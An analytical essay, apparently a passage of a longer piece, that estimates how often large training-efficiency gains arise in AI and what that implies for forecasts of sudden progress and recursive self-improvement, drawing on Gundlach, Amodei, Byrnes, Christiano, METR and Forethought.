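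The breakdown falls short of the older estimate of 22,000× by a factor of 6.5. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that better data, tokenizers, many small innovations or an error in their exponents could explain the gap. Even if none of the missing factor came from the transformer, the transformer's share would still be 59%. The breakdown also stops in 2023, which is a bigger problem. Epoch AI points out that capabilities have recently improved without much growth in training compute, which better data explains more easily than an old invention whose value rises with scale.

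Gundlach and colleagues conclude that progress is more "punctuated" than a smooth exponential trend suggests. Their numbers are better evidence that progress was concentrated in a few innovations than that it came suddenly, because a factor of 4.6 out of the transformer's 352× gain arrived gradually after 2017. On a log scale, a single 10× gain would account for only 15% of 14 years of progress at 3× a year.

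### Amodei's three sizes

People inside AI companies see gains that are never published. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025) that every leading company regularly finds small gains of about 1.2×, sometimes medium ones of about 2×, and "every once in a while" very large ones of about 10×. His guess for the total was 4× a year, up from the 1.68× a year that his team had estimated in a 2020 publication. He treated reasoning training separately, as a change in what developers scale up, so it isn't one of his 10× gains.

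Progress can reach his rate of 4× a year without frequent large gains, since four gains of 1.2× and one of 2× multiply to 4.1×. If all progress at that rate came from 10× gains, there would be 0.6 of them a year. This is an upper limit, because every small or medium gain lowers the number. At the rate of 0.11 to 0.18 a year calculated above, 10× gains would supply about 18% to 30% of the total progress.

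Amodei used the same trend to argue that DeepSeek-V3 was not a breakthrough. On that trend, an equally good model becomes about 4× cheaper to train each year. He judged DeepSeek-V3 to be about 2× behind the best American models, so a training cost 8× below that of American models from a year earlier would have been normal.

Steve Byrnes, who wrote "The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)", doubts Amodei's sizes. Three gains of 10× would already make 1,000×. With the small and medium ones added, Byrnes thinks the account implies at least 3,000× over the seven years that Amodei had worked mainly on transformers. His own estimate for better learning methods since 2018, beyond the transformer itself, is probably under 10×:

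- 2× to 3× from mixture of experts
- less than 1.5× from five smaller changes that Gundlach and colleagues examined
- perhaps 2× from methods they did not cover

Byrnes suspects that Amodei's larger total includes better data, methods for handling long texts, and engineering work that only keeps chips as busy as before. A reader's figures support his point about engineering. Large training runs reached 30% of their chips' maximum speed in 2019, 46% in 2022 and between 38% and 55% in 2024, with no steady rise.

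The same reader objected that DeepSeek and Moonshot AI use more than a dozen methods that Gundlach and colleagues never tested. A coauthor replied that these methods fall outside the period the study covers. Other readers pointed out that Amodei's 4× was a guess about 2025, not all seven years. Byrnes thinks this makes little difference, because easy improvements should have been more plentiful in 2020. He also concedes that he has never trained a language model and that Amodei knows far more about it.

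Published experiments match Amodei's description of the small and medium gains. He gave no examples of the 10× gains and did not say how often they occur. He counted faster use of hardware as well as better learning, so some of the 10× gains may save time or money without reducing the number of operations.

### Why the baseline decides the verdict

Byrnes's estimate implies a much slower background trend. If all gains other than the transformer total 10× in a decade, they improve efficiency by only 1.26× a year. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han) reported a similar rate in a 2026 experiment, with 1.24× a year from better model recipes and 1.57× from recipes and data together.

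The choice between these rates and the usual 3× a year changes how large each gain looks:

| Gain | Years of progress at 3× a year | At 1.57× a year | At 1.26× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5× | 1.5 | 3.6 | 7.0 |
| 10× | 2.1 | 5.1 | 10 |
| 77× | 4.0 | 9.6 | 19 |

AI Impacts calls an advance a substantial discontinuity if it equals at least ten years of progress at the previous rate. If efficiency had been improving by 1.26× a year, the transformer's 77× gain would meet that threshold, because it would equal about 19 years of progress. At 3× a year, it would equal only about four years, and a ten-year jump would require a gain of about 59,000×.

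Both baselines are biased when applied to the transformer. The 3× rate includes the transformer's own gains. The 1.26× rate excludes the largest gain, so comparing that gain with it would make any record with one big event appear to contain a jump. The earlier rate from image recognition, 1.8× a year, avoids both problems. At that rate, the 77× gain equals 7.4 years of progress.

The fairest comparison for a future invention is with all the improvements developers would otherwise have made in the same months, including those to data and post-training. This supports a baseline of at least 3× a year, at which a 10× gain equals about two years of progress or less. The slower rates are more suitable for comparing the new method only with other changes to the model. They would also become more relevant if training budgets stopped growing.

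## What the base rate implies for forecasts of sudden AI progress

If 10× gains keep arriving roughly once every six to nine years, as they have in the past, there is about an even chance of another within five years. One such gain would put training methods at most about two years ahead of their usual trend. A much bigger jump would require several gains reaching the same model together, a large stock of computing power to use with a new method, or AI systems that speed up their own improvement.

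### From a discovery to a released model

A new training method reaches users in four steps:

1. Researchers discover it, usually in models far smaller than the ones their company sells.
2. They test it at larger sizes and adjust the rest of the recipe to suit it.
3. The developer uses it in a full training run, which takes months for a leading model.
4. The developer finishes post-training, tests the model and releases it.

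Experiments use most of the compute in AI research and development (R&D). *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites an estimate that final training runs used only about 10% of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024.

The paper also converts efficiency into capability. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, multiplying training compute by e (about 2.7) adds roughly 6.5 points. If a 10× efficiency gain is as useful as 10× the compute, it adds 15 points, close to the 16-point gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) and Claude Opus 4.8 (2026). The 15-point figure is probably an overestimate, because models with more compute also tend to be newer and use better methods. A developer could also use the gain to train an equally capable model with a tenth of the compute, which would not move the frontier.

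Delay smooths the jump. Suppose a 10× gain comes on top of ordinary progress of 3× a year:

| Time until the gain has its full effect | Growth in efficiency during the first year |
|---|---|
| No large gain | 3× |
| Eight years, as with mixture of experts | 4× |
| Two years, roughly as with the transformer | 9.5× |
| Under a year, as with reasoning training | 30× |

Secrecy makes progress look more sudden from outside. If a company finds three gains of 2× over two years and uses them all in one model, its competitors see a single jump of 8×. Anthropic attributed the gains it could identify in its April 2026 model, Claude Mythos Preview, to human research but withheld the details, so outsiders can't tell whether the gains came from one large advance or several smaller ones.

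A company can make the jump larger by moving compute from experiments to training. If it normally spends 90% of its research compute on experiments, it could pause most of its other research and put up to ten times as much compute into one training run. Combined with a method that makes training 10× more efficient, that would be like an increase in compute of up to 100-fold. The jump can also be larger if a method's advantage grows with scale and researchers discover it late. In an example from Forethought, a method that would give a 3× gain today gives 100× if researchers find it only after compute budgets have grown.

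### The gradual and sudden views

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, is the best-known defender of the gradual view. In the 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds*, he argued that before anyone builds an AI with an enormous effect on the world, someone will build a slightly worse one with a slightly smaller effect. Useful systems attract money and researchers, who find most of the easy improvements before any single improvement could be decisive. Gradual progress in this sense can still be very fast, because Christiano's definition requires only that world economic output double over four years before it first doubles within one year.

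Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, expects a few decisive advances instead. One of his arguments, drawn from evolution, is that a modest change in design may produce an enormous change in ability. Human brains are about three times as large as those of chimpanzees and have a similar structure, yet only humans developed science.

Yudkowsky also compares AI to a nuclear chain reaction, which dies out if each fission triggers 0.99 others on average but grows 21,000-fold in 1,000 generations if each triggers 1.01. AI could likewise improve at an unremarkable pace until each improvement enables more than one further improvement of the same size.

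Christiano's reply to the evolutionary argument is that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for their ability to develop technology, so a small change could release a lot of unused potential. AI companies try to make every model as useful as they can, which leaves less potential unused.

The record of training efficiency doesn't fully fit either view. The transformer's gain of 5× to 10× over the best alternatives was too large to count as a small step. But it didn't give one developer a decisive lead, because others adopted the design within a year or two. Even a rival without a 10× method could catch up through about 17 months of growth in training compute at the recent rate of 5× a year. The record can't be used to test the chain-reaction argument, because humans did nearly all the research that produced these gains.

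Steve Byrnes combines parts of both views in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. He starts from the idea, which he associates with Christiano, that machine-learning researchers quickly get close to the best results their data and hardware allow. Christiano suggested in 2018 that 20 good graduate students from 1990, given the data, hardware and software tools of 2017, could plausibly have come near the state of the art in three years. If that is right, progress mostly follows hardware and data, which tend to grow steadily.

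Byrnes nevertheless expects sudden progress, because he makes an exception for new paradigms that are hard to discover. Once someone found one, researchers would soon develop it close to its full potential, without a long series of weaker systems to serve as a warning. He also expects the next paradigm to need little compute and no large training dataset, so researchers could run experiments much faster than with language models.

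The years since 2017 support only part of this. Four later changes to the transformer's components made it only 1.33× as efficient in small models, which looks like quick saturation. But mixture of experts took eight years to reach a gain of 5× to 7×, and better data added 12× in six years. A field that had saturated quickly would not have had such large gains left to find. Byrnes calls the analogy with language models weak evidence, and it can't be used to test his expectations about data and compute. A reader of his essay drew the opposite conclusion from the same history, that improvements in software alone will probably level off, slowing AI progress until developers greatly increase their compute.

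Gundlach and colleagues also expect rare, large advances. They describe long periods of small refinements between changes of architecture, and they think future progress may depend on fundamentally new designs. But in their account, a new architecture has its full effect only as budgets grow, and companies with the most compute benefit most. The discovery would therefore be sudden, but most of its effect would be gradual. This account fits the transformer well but reasoning training less so, since reasoning training came after the period they studied and had a large effect within months.

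### Whether AI research changes the rate

The past rate comes from years when people did almost all the research, but AI now does a growing share. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR is a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and its staff had access to internal data and interviewed about 15 employees.

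Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the current acceleration, and tentatively attributes about 80% of it to AI assistance. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But its estimate of the acceleration ranges from 1.1× to 2.9× depending on how it analyzed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4× when models from other companies are included. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, less than a year away.

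If training compute keeps growing at the same rate, doubling the pace of capability growth requires methods to improve at more than twice their previous pace. Suppose compute grows 5× a year and better methods contribute another 3×, for a combined 15× a year. Doubling that pace on a logarithmic scale gives 15², or 225× a year. With compute still growing 5×, methods would have to contribute 45× a year. If the combined pace rose by a factor of 1.4 instead of 2, methods would have to contribute only about 9×.

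Even an efficiency gain of 45× a year would not show that large individual gains have become common, because 21 gains of 1.2× multiply to about the same total. Outsiders can't tell which kind of gain Anthropic is finding. METR reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to remove information that could help other developers.

Public experiments suggest that AI is better at finding small gains than large ones. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by Epoch AI of whether models can invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had never seen. In the human method, a model teaches itself from its own earlier mistakes. Despite experiments using thousands of dollars' worth of chip time, the best attempt by a recent leading model achieved only 15% of the human method's gain.

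Prime Intellect, an AI company, ran an optimizer contest for agents without internet access. The starting program took 3,290 training steps, and the human record was 2,600. Some models did much better than others, but none found a fundamentally new method. A METR study of the NanoGPT speedrun, cited in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, compared the cost of improvements by agents and people. Human work cost about $2,500 for each 1% increase in speed. Agents were cheaper at first, but their results nearly stopped improving after a few thousand dollars per run.

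These tests cover one method and two versions of a small contest, and companies may have stronger unreleased models. If AI speeds up only small gains, the estimated rate of 10× gains stays the same. If AI also doubles the rate of large gains, the chance of another 10× gain within five years rises from 37% to 55% for pre-training alone, or from 53% to 74% if reasoning training counts as a past case.

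Faster ordinary progress would also make a large gain stand out less. A 10× gain equals about two years of progress at 3× a year, but only seven months at 45× a year. If step changes are measured by how many years of prior progress they equal, they could therefore become rarer even as AI became harder for everyone else to keep up with.

### Growth spurts

AI could also cause a jump without any single large invention, if better models speed up the research that produces the next ones. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* calls this a self-sustaining acceleration if progress would keep speeding up even with a fixed number of researchers and a fixed amount of compute. In its simplest version, the condition is

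r × p × 6.5 > 1

Here r is the growth rate of training efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort, and p is the proportional increase in research productivity from one more point on the capabilities index. The 6.5 is the number of index points gained when effective compute rises by a factor of e. Under the paper's assumption that efficiency and research effort both grow 3× a year, r is 1, so p must exceed 1/6.5, or about 15%.

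Anthropic engineers reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. The paper spreads this increase over the 16 points gained since Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which gives about 9% more productivity per point. According to the paper, the fourfold estimate is very likely too high. A doubling of productivity over the same period would give 4% per point.

An acceleration can pass the threshold and still fade, which the paper calls a growth spurt. Suppose two parts of training each use half the compute. If AI cuts the compute for one of them by a factor of 100, the total falls from 100 units to 50.5, a gain of just under 2×. Further work on that part can then save at most another 0.5 units. Some parts, such as how fully the software uses its chips, also have little room to improve.

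The paper predicts that AI will help most where results are easy to check, such as making trained models run faster, and less with new architectures. On that view, the most likely result is a burst of small and medium gains, with little change in how often an innovation like the transformer appears.

### The compute bottleneck

AI researchers need compute to test their ideas. If a company's final training run takes 10^26 FLOP and it has nine times as much compute for experiments, it can run 900 tests at 1% of full size, or nine at full size. Having a thousand times as many ideas would not let it run more tests, although better judgment about which ideas to test would help.

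Scale-dependent gains are also smaller when compute is limited. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that at a budget of 10^16 FLOP, better algorithms may have improved efficiency only about 20-fold in a decade, less than the 32-fold improvement in hardware that Moore's law would give. Using figures from the first version of the Gundlach paper, Forethought calculated that the compute needed for a given loss halved about every 7 months with budgets growing as they actually did, but would have halved only about every 13 months if every model had been trained on 10^18 FLOP. Even at that fixed budget, the transformer accounted for most of the progress.

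A halving time of 13 months is an improvement of about 1.9× a year. Using different rates in the condition for self-sustaining acceleration, while research effort still grows 3× a year, moves the threshold a long way:

| Yearly gain in training efficiency | Basis | Required productivity increase per point |
|---|---|---|
| 1.9× | Forethought, fixed budget | 26% |
| 3× | *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* | 15% |
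| 10× | Anson Ho's guess for all stages of training | 7% |

The estimated 9% is above the last threshold but far below the first, so whether AI progress can already sustain its own acceleration depends on how much past progress came from better methods and how much from using old methods at larger scale.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* illustrates an extreme bottleneck with the formula

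capability = min(A, T) × T

where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. If T is 10, raising A from 5 to 10 doubles capability, but raising it from 10 to 1,000 does nothing until the developer gets more compute. No one has shown that real training works this way, but AI researchers under such a limit would soon run out of useful improvements.

But researchers may have found methods that work best at large scale because they expected budgets to grow. The paper suggests that AI systems with fixed compute would instead look for methods that make better use of small runs, as academic researchers already do to some extent. Anson Ho wrote in an earlier essay for Epoch AI that improvements in data may depend less on compute, so better practice problems for reinforcement learning might be enough for rapid progress.

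Forethought argues that scale dependence can also make a software-driven jump more likely, because AI researchers working with runs of 10^32 FLOP might find many methods that give no benefit at 10^27.

The compute bottleneck led Ho to consider such a software explosion less likely than he had before. He still gave about a 15% chance that, once AI research is automated, training would become 100,000 times more efficient within a year. That would take five 10× gains in one year, which would be almost impossible at the past rate, so nearly all of the 15% comes from the possibility that the past rate stops applying.

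The bottleneck also affects proposals to control AI development. One proposed treaty would cap training runs at 10^24 FLOP and restrict research on algorithms, partly because the compute needed for a given capability falls 3× a year. At that rate, in about four years a run at the cap would match a 10^26 FLOP run using today's methods. At 1.9× a year, this would take about seven years. Forethought concludes that a cap would work better than its supporters assumed and that there is less need to ban research.

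The opposite policy, slowing algorithmic progress while allowing larger training runs, looks harder. A plan called *AI 2040* takes this approach and would let training runs grow from 10^26 to 10^32 FLOP by 2035. If an undiscovered method's advantage grew with compute as quickly as the transformer's advantage over the LSTM did, it would become about 48 times larger over that range. Forethought therefore doubts that developers could avoid finding such a method.

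### Why large gains can look small at first

The same growth makes a method hard to recognize early. Suppose a new design only equals the old one at 10^22 FLOP, but its advantage grows with compute at the rate that Gundlach and colleagues fitted to transformers and LSTMs:

| Budget for the old design (FLOP) | Gain from the new design |
|---|---|
| 10^20 | 0.3× |
| 10^21 | 0.5× |
| 10^22 | 1× |
| 10^24 | 3.6× |
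| 10^26 | 13× |

A team that screened ideas at 10^20 FLOP would reject this one, because it would appear to need more than three times as much compute as the old design. Small tests can also make an idea look better than it would be at larger scale. Forethought cites a study in which filtering the training data helped when compute was limited, but with enough compute it was best not to filter at all.

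Testing a method at several compute budgets shows whether its gain grows with scale. Four runs at 10^20, 10^21, 10^22 and 10^23 FLOP take about 0.1% as much compute as one run at 10^26, so a large company can run them for its most promising ideas. Extrapolating the results accurately is still difficult, especially since researchers have usually had years to tune the old method and only weeks to tune the new one. Some methods also work only above a certain threshold. For example, reasoning training teaches a model nothing if the model never solves a practice problem, so tests on very small models would show no upward trend to extrapolate.

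### Observations that should change a forecast

Some observations bear on how often large gains occur, and others on how suddenly they would take effect:

| Observation | Effect on the forecast |
|---|---|
| A new method's gain over a well-tuned baseline grows across three or more budgets | Raises the chance of a large gain |
| A second developer reproduces a gain of 5× or more at 1% or more of a leading model's budget | Raises it strongly |
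| AI agents achieve most of the gain of a human method they have not seen, instead of 15% | Raises the expected rate of large gains |
| Research productivity rises by more than about 15% per point on the capabilities index | Raises the chance of self-sustaining acceleration |
| A company moves much of its experimental compute into one training run | Raises the size of a possible jump |
| A model is far above trend on many unrelated tests without more training compute | Suggests that a large gain, or several, has already happened |
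| Promising methods keep losing their advantage at larger budgets | Lowers the chance of a large gain |
| Agents still stop improving after a few thousand dollars of work | Lowers the expected effect of AI research |
| Faster progress appears only in programming, mathematics and other easily checked tasks | Lowers the chance of a broad jump |
| Growth in training budgets slows | Lowers the payoff from scale-dependent methods, unless researchers switch to methods suited to small runs |

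Several of these signs may be visible only inside companies, which can be late to announce them. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold by mid-July. Public tests are also becoming less informative. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) concludes that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure as they improve.
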